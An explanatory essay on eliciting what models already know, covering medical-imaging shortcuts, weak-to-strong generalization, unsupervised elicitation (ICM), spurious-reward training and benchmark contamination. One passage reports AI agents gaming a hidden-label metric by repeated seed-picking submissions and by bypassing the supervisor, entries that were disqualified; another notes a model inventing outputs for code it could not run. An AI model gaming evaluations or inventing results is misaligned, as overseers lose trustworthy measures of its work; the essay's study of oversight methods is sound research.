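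The network also seems to have learned something new from the labels, whereas Burns and colleagues hope to elicit what language models already know. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) trained only the last layers of a network of the same type, leaving the features in its earlier layers unchanged, and reported an AUC of about 0.67 for sex. The existing features therefore contained only weak information about sex, and reaching 0.97 presumably takes new features, more data or both.

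An outcome label helps only if the image contains information about the outcome. Poplin and colleagues' network estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the mean age. For body mass index, its average error was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the mean.

### Clinics, cameras and race

The knee network may have based its predictions partly on signs of where each X-ray was taken, such as a scratch on the scanner. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design on X-rays from the same dataset, and it identified the clinic that took each X-ray with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and outcomes differed between clinics, so a network could improve its predictions by recognising the clinic.

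The 2021 team had checked for this by adjusting for the clinic, along with age, sex, weight, smoking, earlier injuries and several other factors. The link between the score and pain weakened by about a fifth but remained strong. The team also retrained the network five times, each time leaving out one of the five clinics and testing on it. A network can't have learned how much pain to expect at a clinic that was missing from its training data. On the left-out clinics, the score explained 13% of the variation in pain on average, compared with 10% for the grade. It accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Clinic recognition may therefore have contributed to the 43%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

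Race is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the network could tell from an X-ray that a patient was Black, it could predict more pain for that reason alone, and the unexplained gap would shrink even if the network had found no extra damage in the knee. The team showed that the score predicts pain better than the grade does both among Black patients and among other patients. But a score that mixed real damage with race recognition could also do better than the grade in both groups.

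For better evidence, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. The score still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team attributes the difference to the diversity of the mixed groups, which may include kinds of damage that are rare in non-Black patients. But losing the ability to recognise race would produce the same drop, so only about a fifth of the gap is reasonably safe from the objection that the network relies on race.

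All five clinics followed the same imaging protocol, and the team asked for tests in independent populations. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of a related task, predicting how the disease will develop. Of these, 32 had trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and the review does not count a left-out clinic from that dataset as truly independent. Only nine studies tested their models on independent data, where the median AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.81 on internal tests. The review doesn't assess the 2021 network, but that network's lead over the grade on left-out clinics was only three percentage points, so a modest loss elsewhere could remove it.

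Differences between clinics or cameras are a much less likely explanation for the retinal result. An AUC of 0.97 requires a cue that separates nearly all men from nearly all women, and clinics are unlikely to differ that much in their share of men. UK Biobank, the source of the larger test group, also photographed everyone with the same model of camera.

Networks can gain more from shortcuts in some datasets than in others. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper, compares two collections of chest X-rays and finds clearer signs of a shortcut related to sex in one than in the other. It attributes such differences to the institution, the patients and how people produced the data. Finding little sign of a shortcut in one collection is therefore weak evidence that another is free of it.

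Some outcome labels also depend on human decisions. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (Salman, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses X-rays to predict whether patients will have their other knee replaced. Gillani and colleagues warn against treating surgery as a measure of disease, because it also depends on insurance, access to care and race. A network trained to predict surgery will partly learn the effects of these factors on who gets an operation.

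### What the networks respond to

The 2021 team could not say which features of the knee its network used. Its heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, highlighted the joint rather than the edges or markings of the X-ray. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they came from smaller networks, not the one that reached 0.97. Nearly a decade later, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) says the features that reveal sex remain elusive.

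Heat maps are weak evidence against a confounder. In the 2025 paper *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered parts of medical images and found that networks can use medically irrelevant regions. In their work on the eye disease glaucoma, they also warn that a heat map can highlight the correct region while the network uses the wrong feature within it.

Damage to soft tissue could be the missing signal in the knee. Radiologists look for it on MRI scans because ordinary X-rays don't show cartilage directly, but *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer it from ordinary X-rays in early disease. Soft-tissue damage is probably not the full explanation, though. About a fifth of the observations in the 2021 experiment came with radiologists' readings of an MRI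 scan. In that group, the MRI and X-ray readings together explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the network's score explained 20% from the X-ray alone.

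## Strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak labels may only need to elicit what a large language model already learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in 2023, using small language models as the labellers. In nearly every setting, a large model trained on a small model's labels scored higher than the small model, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

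### Three training runs

The small model stands in for a person who has to supervise a more capable system. Each experiment needs three training runs:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

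They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the performance gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A PGR of 100% means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Even then, the student would not exceed recorded human knowledge, because the ceiling model also learned from answers that people already had.

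All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest, which were roughly at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as science, common sense and ethics, which Burns and colleagues rewrote as yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT.

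| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | PGR with the best additional method |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students, about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed labels up in steps |
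| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, with help from the correct answers |

Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor. They leave open why reward modelling went so much worse. In reward modelling, the right answer is whatever a particular rater preferred. Pretraining text may contain less about that than about school science, but this is only a guess.

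The 30–40% for reward modelling combines two steps. First, the researchers had the student practise predicting the text of the chatbot replies, without telling it which replies the raters preferred. This alone added 10 to 20 percentage points. But people or stronger models had written some of those replies, so the student may have learned from them what a good reply looks like. Second, the researchers stopped training when the student did best against the correct answers. They call this cheating, since the correct answers would be unknown in a real case.

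### Letting the student overrule its labels

Ordinary training penalises the student for every departure from the weak label, even when the label is wrong. For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which has the same effect as replacing each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. If α, the weight on the student's answer, is 0.75, as it is for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. The target therefore favours "true", even though the weak label favours "false". The researchers raise α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly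 from the weak labels at first.

Giving more weight to the student's own judgement during training raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The weak labels were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The student's judgement came mostly from pretraining.

The student's training also used one fact about the answer key, which was that about half of the correct answers were "true". The researchers had balanced the datasets this way beforehand, and they set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "true". They report that this usually made little difference, though it helped significantly in a few settings.

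Other results also suggest that the largest models already had most of the ability. On seven of the language datasets, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Five examples can hardly teach a subject, yet for the largest models this prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

Weak labels also changed what was going on inside the network. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the activity in the student's last layer. It averaged 72% on a student without fine-tuning, compared with 82% for a student fully fine-tuned on correct answers. If they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the classifier reached 78%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read off, even though many of the labels were wrong. (The classifier itself still needed correct answers for its training.)

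### Where the supervisors got their answers

The weak supervisors were trained on correct answers, so the student receives information about those answers indirectly, through the supervisors' labels. In the medical example, this would be like letting the nine non-experts study the physicians' key for half of the questions before they labelled the rest. The researchers also checked the students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

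Burns and colleagues suggest testing human labellers, such as eight- or nine-year-olds supervising a strong model, but leave this to future work. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Without them, nobody knows whether the results from weak-model labellers carry over to people, because a strong model's gain depends on which mistakes its labeller makes, not just how many.

To show this, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. In one set they flipped randomly chosen answers, and the student often kept improving throughout training, much as the digit-reading networks did with scattered errors. In another they flipped the answers to the longest questions, and the student soon learned to reproduce those errors.

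Even with ordinary weak labels, students often improved at first, then began to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Small language models seem to make mistakes that are hard for large ones to imitate.

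Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. Future models will probably have good internal representations of what people think and say, whereas the strong models in their experiments had no comparable representation of a small model's errors. A model trained on millions of forum posts could learn from the nine non-experts' labels to answer the way a layperson would. It would then repeat popular misconceptions even if it had also learned the correct medical facts.

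As an extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the last figure varied widely between tasks. Real human labels would not appear in the question, so the test is harsher than the real situation. But it shows that a student can lose nearly all of its advantage without losing any knowledge, because the pretrained model was the same in both cases.

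### Pretraining leakage

The second caveat is that the pretraining text contained human answers to many of these tasks, at least indirectly, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. One of the datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions, and they think it highly likely that similar questions were in the GPT-4 family's training text. When a student correctly answers such a question that its supervisor got wrong, the answer most likely came from text written by someone who knew it.

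Burns and colleagues raise the issue with future models that surpass people in mind. Abilities that such a model did not learn from human text might be harder to bring out than something it had read many times.

Chess shows how much the pretraining data matters. According to the appendix on the chess puzzles, the GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. That would be well above average on Lichess's scale, but the appendix doesn't specify the scale. The ChessFormers, by contrast, were trained only on weak players' games. The stronger players' games still weren't a reliable source of puzzle answers, because strong players don't always find the best move.

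Burns and colleagues also measured how well each large model solved puzzles without any fine-tuning. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning on the weak labels. The PGR can hide this because it measures progress from the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the ceiling model solves 60%, and the student solves 40% before fine-tuning and 35% after. The PGR is then 37.5%, even though the labels made the student worse. Telling whether the labels helped therefore requires comparing the student's scores before and after fine-tuning.

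In a related experiment, the models were trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. Lichess rates each puzzle by how difficult people find it. The training puzzles were rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and the hard test puzzles were rated 2000 or more. Over all test puzzles, the trained models beat the original models, and they often improved on puzzles rated as high as 1500. On the hard puzzles they did no better than the original models, and sometimes slightly worse. Either the models lacked the ability to solve hard puzzles or training on easy ones could not bring it out. This is discouraging for the idea of having people label only the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to the model.

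### A student that had never seen a label

To avoid pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into 1,000 categories such as animal species and household objects. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each.

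| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 57.7% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5% |

(Burns and colleagues report 57.8% for the first student, presumably because they calculated it from unrounded accuracies.) Both students clearly beat their supervisor, although their pretraining included no labels for any photograph. So a student can outperform its labeller without having seen the answers in pretraining. The second student had the higher score but the lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher.

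The students still depended on people in other ways. AlexNet passed on categories it had learned from human labels. DINO's developers had pretrained it on ImageNet photographs, which people had selected as examples of particular categories. DINO learns by giving similar internal descriptions to different crops of the same photograph. If the photograph shows a well-framed tiger, as in Lao's example, most of the crops contain some of the tiger, so the network learns a description that suits tigers. A test with randomly aimed cameras would show how much the framing matters.

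The students may have improved on AlexNet by learning its most common label for each group of similar photographs. The 40,000 photographs cover 1,000 categories, or about 40 per category, and AlexNet labels roughly 23 of those correctly on average. If DINO gives similar photographs similar descriptions, the classifier can learn one name for each cluster, and AlexNet's most common answer within a cluster is usually right. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it resembles the denoising in the chess and eye-disease experiments, except that the student's own pretraining determines which cases belong together.

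### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A simple classifier on top of an unchanged network is also the easiest case to treat mathematically. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the following result for it:

error(student) ≤ error(supervisor) − disagreement(student, supervisor)

All three terms are average squared differences. The first two measure how far each model's answers are from the truth, and the last measures how far the trained student's answers are from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

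Failing to copy the weak labels exactly can make the student more accurate. The student can produce only the answers that its internal features allow, and training selects whichever of these is closest to the labels. Geometrically, the possible answers form a flat surface, the weak labels are a point above it, and training selects the point on the surface directly below. If the truth also lies on the surface, the labels, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle. The part of the labels that the student couldn't reproduce is then error, and by Pythagoras's theorem the student is closer to the truth than the labels are.

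This works only if the student's features allow it to express the right answers. A student can also disagree with its supervisor because it is bad at the task. Charikar and colleagues prove a version for students whose features can only approximate the right answers, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. They point out that one can measure the disagreement without an answer key and use it to predict the gain. The prediction assumes that pretraining gave the student suitable features, so it can't explain where the knowledge came from. The formula does match the experiment that included the supervisor's verdict in the question, because a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has zero disagreement and therefore zero guaranteed gain.

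*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) looks for the source of the gain in the unlabelled examples. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a weak labeller sorts film reviews by looking for words like "awful" and misses irony. Some negative reviews contain both such a word and irony. The labeller marks these correctly because of the word, and a stronger model can learn from them that this kind of irony also signals a negative review. It can then recognise negative reviews that contain only the irony, which the labeller gets wrong. The paper calls the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density. In its experiments, real datasets with more overlap tended to produce larger gains. In a simulation with very little overlap, the strong model risked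 losing some of its accuracy on easy cases as well.

Under this mechanism, the extra answers need not come from anything the student read in pretraining. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for a small student network that starts from random weights. Their artificial data contains easy signals, hard signals and noise, and the weak model can only guess on examples without easy signals. With enough data, and enough examples that contain both signals, the student's error falls almost to zero. In their simulations, the error climbs back to nearly the weak model's level if training continues until the student reproduces every weak label.

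Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that language models need pretraining to learn from a weaker model's labels. In their mathematical model, the student has to find one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. A randomly chosen starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and they cite a proof that training from there makes no progress on hard tasks, even with correct labels. Pretraining gives the student a better start. Once the student is within a certain angle of the correct direction, training on the weak labels moves it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further progress. Their own proof of this holds only for a tiny angle, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, though in simulations a start within about 50 degrees was sometimes close enough.

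Yao and colleagues disagree with Oh and colleagues less than it seems. They define a hard task as one that lacks the simple trends a randomly initialised network could follow, so the need for pretraining is partly built into their assumptions. They also acknowledge that, in special settings, a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. To study real language models, they tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots did not outperform their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. This is good evidence that pretraining matters in practice. It doesn't show whether pretraining gave the models the answers or only features that helped them learn from the labels, because later snapshots have more of both.

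### Better methods, and AI agents that search for them

Much of the later work is about choosing which weak labels to ignore. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. The strong model then trains on its own answers to those questions and on weak labels for the rest. They report better results than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each of its labels is correct. The student trains only on labels predicted to be correct, and can then supervise an even larger student.

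*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that filtering out wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that the student does poorly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on two mathematics benchmarks it raised the PGR to as much as 100% for some models. At 100%, a student does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. A higher PGR from any of these methods doesn't mean that the weak supervisor knew more than people had thought. Lang and colleagues, in particular, improve their results by using fewer of the supervisor's labels.

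The largest improvement so far comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After another five days they reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000.

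Wen and colleagues hid the correct labels from the agents but let them submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so repeated submission can raise the PGR without improving the method. Some agents exploited this by trying different random seeds and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Others ignored the supervisor. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the student to choose it every time. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

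New tasks are a better check on the remaining methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the researchers allowed some retuning but no changes to the method itself. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's answers before any training, which are much less accurate for code.

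The agents' other successful methods also relied on the student's own knowledge. One that reached 0.93 searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It uses the weak labels to decide which end of the pattern means "better", then trains the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the weak label agree. Finally, it adjusts the student so that its verdict stays the same when the two replies swap places. Wen and colleagues say that memorised pretraining data can't solve their tasks by itself, but a student can still have learned from human writing what a helpful reply looks like without having seen a particular pair of replies.

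Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method combines the weak labels with the student's initial preferences to work out which labels are probably wrong. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies. The resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

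## Language models trained with no labels or with random ones

Several of the best weak-to-strong methods made the student rely more on its own predictions and less on its supervisor's labels. Other researchers have trained language models with no outside labels, or with random rewards. If a model improves about as much this way as it does with correct labels, it can't have learned the answers from the correct labels.

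If a model does badly when trained on random labels, it didn't necessarily get its knowledge from the real ones. Suppose the company in the medical example shuffles its nine labellers' answers, so that they are unrelated to the questions, and trains the model again. If the model still scores about 70, the labellers taught it no medicine. If the score collapses, they may have taught it some, or they may only have shown it what the task was.

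### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), a way for a pretrained model to label its own training data. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, give the model a set of questions and a short description of the task, but no answers. ICM searches for the set of labels that is most coherent as a whole, according to the model. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

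Coherence has two parts, the first of which is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record how probable it finds the hidden label. Do this for every label and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

The paper illustrates this with pairs of claims about which of two acts is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and another compares cheating on a programming test with writing correct code. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, each label makes the other easier to predict, because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness. Labels that favour honesty and cheating fit no concept the model has.

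A set in which every label is "true" would also be easy to predict. The second part of the score therefore subtracts a point for each contradiction, for example when "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both have the label "true":

U(D) = α × P(D) − number of contradictions

The researchers usually set the weight α to 50. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It searches as follows:

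1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, keep whichever consistent combination of the two scores best.
4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

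The last step lets the search undo early mistakes. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

They tested ICM with Llama 3.1, an open model family from Meta, on four yes-or-no tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, and in the fourth task it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows test accuracy after training on three kinds of label.

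| Task | Source of the reference labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer key | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Answer key | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | One crowd worker per pair | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author gender | Bloggers' own reports | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Without further training, the Llama models scored 60% on TruthfulQA but did no better than guessing on GSM8K (48%) and Alpaca (50%). ICM brought the GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores within about a point of those from training on the answer key, without using any correct answers. People still chose the questions, described the task and wrote the consistency rules. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls the search unsupervised but the full pipeline semi-supervised, because the pipeline includes the pretrained model.

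The Alpaca result needs a more careful reading because the test key also came from people, as the majority view of four on each pair. A model trained on single crowd workers' verdicts picks up their individual quirks, and ICM may have won by 2.5 points simply by avoiding that noise. It can't have judged better than the pooled labellers on this test, since their majority view defines the correct answer.

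To check whether the models merely tolerate wrong labels, the researchers also corrupted correct labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on the corrupted labels did substantially worse than those trained on ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the labels work by identifying a concept the model already has, and random errors make that concept harder to identify.

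### Which of two bloggers is a man

The author-gender task is the most interesting of the four because people are bad at it. Each question pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman. The posts come from a research collection whose bloggers reported their own gender, so the correct answers don't depend on a labeller's judgement. The researchers hired five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, who were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

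ICM reached 79.7% without labels, less than a percentage point below the 80.5% from training on the bloggers' own reports. The model could evidently already tell male from female authors about as well as this kind of training could teach it to, and needed only to learn that this was the task. Prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring out the full ability.

A majority vote among the five annotators might have scored higher than 60%. The 53.8% must be an average over individual answers, because it matches 129 right answers out of 240 (five people times 48 pairs) but no whole number of pairs out of 48. If the 60% is also an average and the five people err independently, a majority vote would score about 68%. ICM would still be well ahead, so the model probably does exceed its pooled labellers, although five people and 100 pairs are a small sample.

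The extra answers most likely came from pretraining. A lot of web text appears near its author's name or a pronoun for the author, and a model that learns to predict such text can learn which words and topics are more common among men or women. The name or pronoun works as an outcome label, like the patient's sex in the retinal records. Some of the knowledge may also have come from experts, since the blog collection comes from a 2006 paper on how age and gender affect blogging.

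The model could also have been trained on these blogs and their authors' profiles. The researchers couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data. They argue that contamination is unlikely to explain their results in general, partly because the untrained models score so poorly and partly because Llama models don't show the suspicious behaviour that Qwen models do (described below). Neither argument is specific to the blog collection. A low score before training is also weak evidence, because a model can memorise an answer and still fail to give it when asked in an unfamiliar way. Posts written after Llama's pretraining would be a better test.

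### When the most salient pattern is not the true one

ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers made up a rule that poems mentioning the sun are better. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. A few labelled examples would have revealed the rule.

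The larger set of human labels also did better than ICM in a more realistic case, where the researchers trained reward models from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat training on 512 high-quality human labels by 6%, but it did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to guessing, the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Those labels either taught the model something or brought out an ability that coherence alone could not.

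When the researchers used the two kinds of reward model to train chat assistants, the assistants performed about equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the replies, so people might have ranked them differently.

Coherent labels for the wrong question are a worse outcome than chance-level performance. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* had already raised this problem for an earlier method, which looked inside a network for patterns that take opposite values for a statement and its negation. The paper proves that arbitrary features can meet this requirement, so the requirement doesn't single out truth. ICM's consistency rule has the same gap, because someone who always labels the longer of two replies as better never contradicts themselves.

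Mutual predictability also favours whatever pattern is most salient to the model, although it was meant to help. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests a range of methods on political statements that have one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. When asked for factual correctness, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. In a similar test on online comments, nearly all methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked for explicitness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' summary of this work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that no technique tested was reliable on all three challenges.

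ICM's result on TruthfulQA is somewhat reassuring, because the dataset consists of questions on which popular belief is wrong, and ICM was still right about 91% of the time. But measuring that accuracy required an answer key. On questions that nobody can answer, a coherent set of popular errors could look as good as a coherent set of truths.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Researchers have run a more drastic version of the same test with reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model on mathematics by having a program compare its final answer with an answer key and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before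 this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. This rarely worked on other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse with the useless rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with correct ones.

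The training algorithm explains how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. It has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the words of answers with above-average rewards more probable and those of answers with below-average rewards less probable. Random rewards make good answers less probable as often as more probable, so one would expect these changes to cancel out.

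The pushes don't quite cancel, because the algorithm also limits how far a word's probability can move in one round, for example to within 20% of its old value. Once a probability is outside this band, pushes further out have no effect, but pushes back towards the band still work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A word with a probability of 50% has a band from 40% to 60%, so it can be corrected in either direction. A word with a probability of 85% has a band from 68% to 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so it can only be corrected upward.

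Random rewards therefore make the model even more likely to write what it already tended to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that such training mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are, somewhat as lowering the temperature did for the chess models. When Shao and colleagues switched the limit off, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

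Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program in 65% of its answers and then made up the program's output, since it had no means of running code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of the model's answers contained code. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

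Shao and colleagues got much of this gain without any training. When they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points to 64.4%. Llama and OLMo models got worse with the same opening. They report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points. The starting score of 49.4% was evidently a poor measure of what the model could do.

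Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no code, the gain from the box reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers without code still improved scores on MATH-500, perhaps because training also reduced other faults, such as repetition.

The random run is a useful control. If Shao and colleagues had reported only the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards, readers would have concluded that the answer key taught the model a lot of mathematics. The comparison shows that the key's information might have been needed for less than eight of those points. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that other researchers include such runs as a routine check and test more than one model family.

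### Problems the model had seen before

If a model gets better at a mathematics test after training with no labels or random ones, it may already have been skilled at mathematics or it may have memorised the test. To check, Wu and colleagues gave a model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. A model that has never seen a problem can't reliably reproduce the rest, and the incomplete problem has no definite answer.

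In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the problem word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different problem. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing 40% exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
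| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The last two tests are too recent to be in the model's training data. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, slightly more than the 49.4% it got on complete problems in Shao and colleagues' setup.

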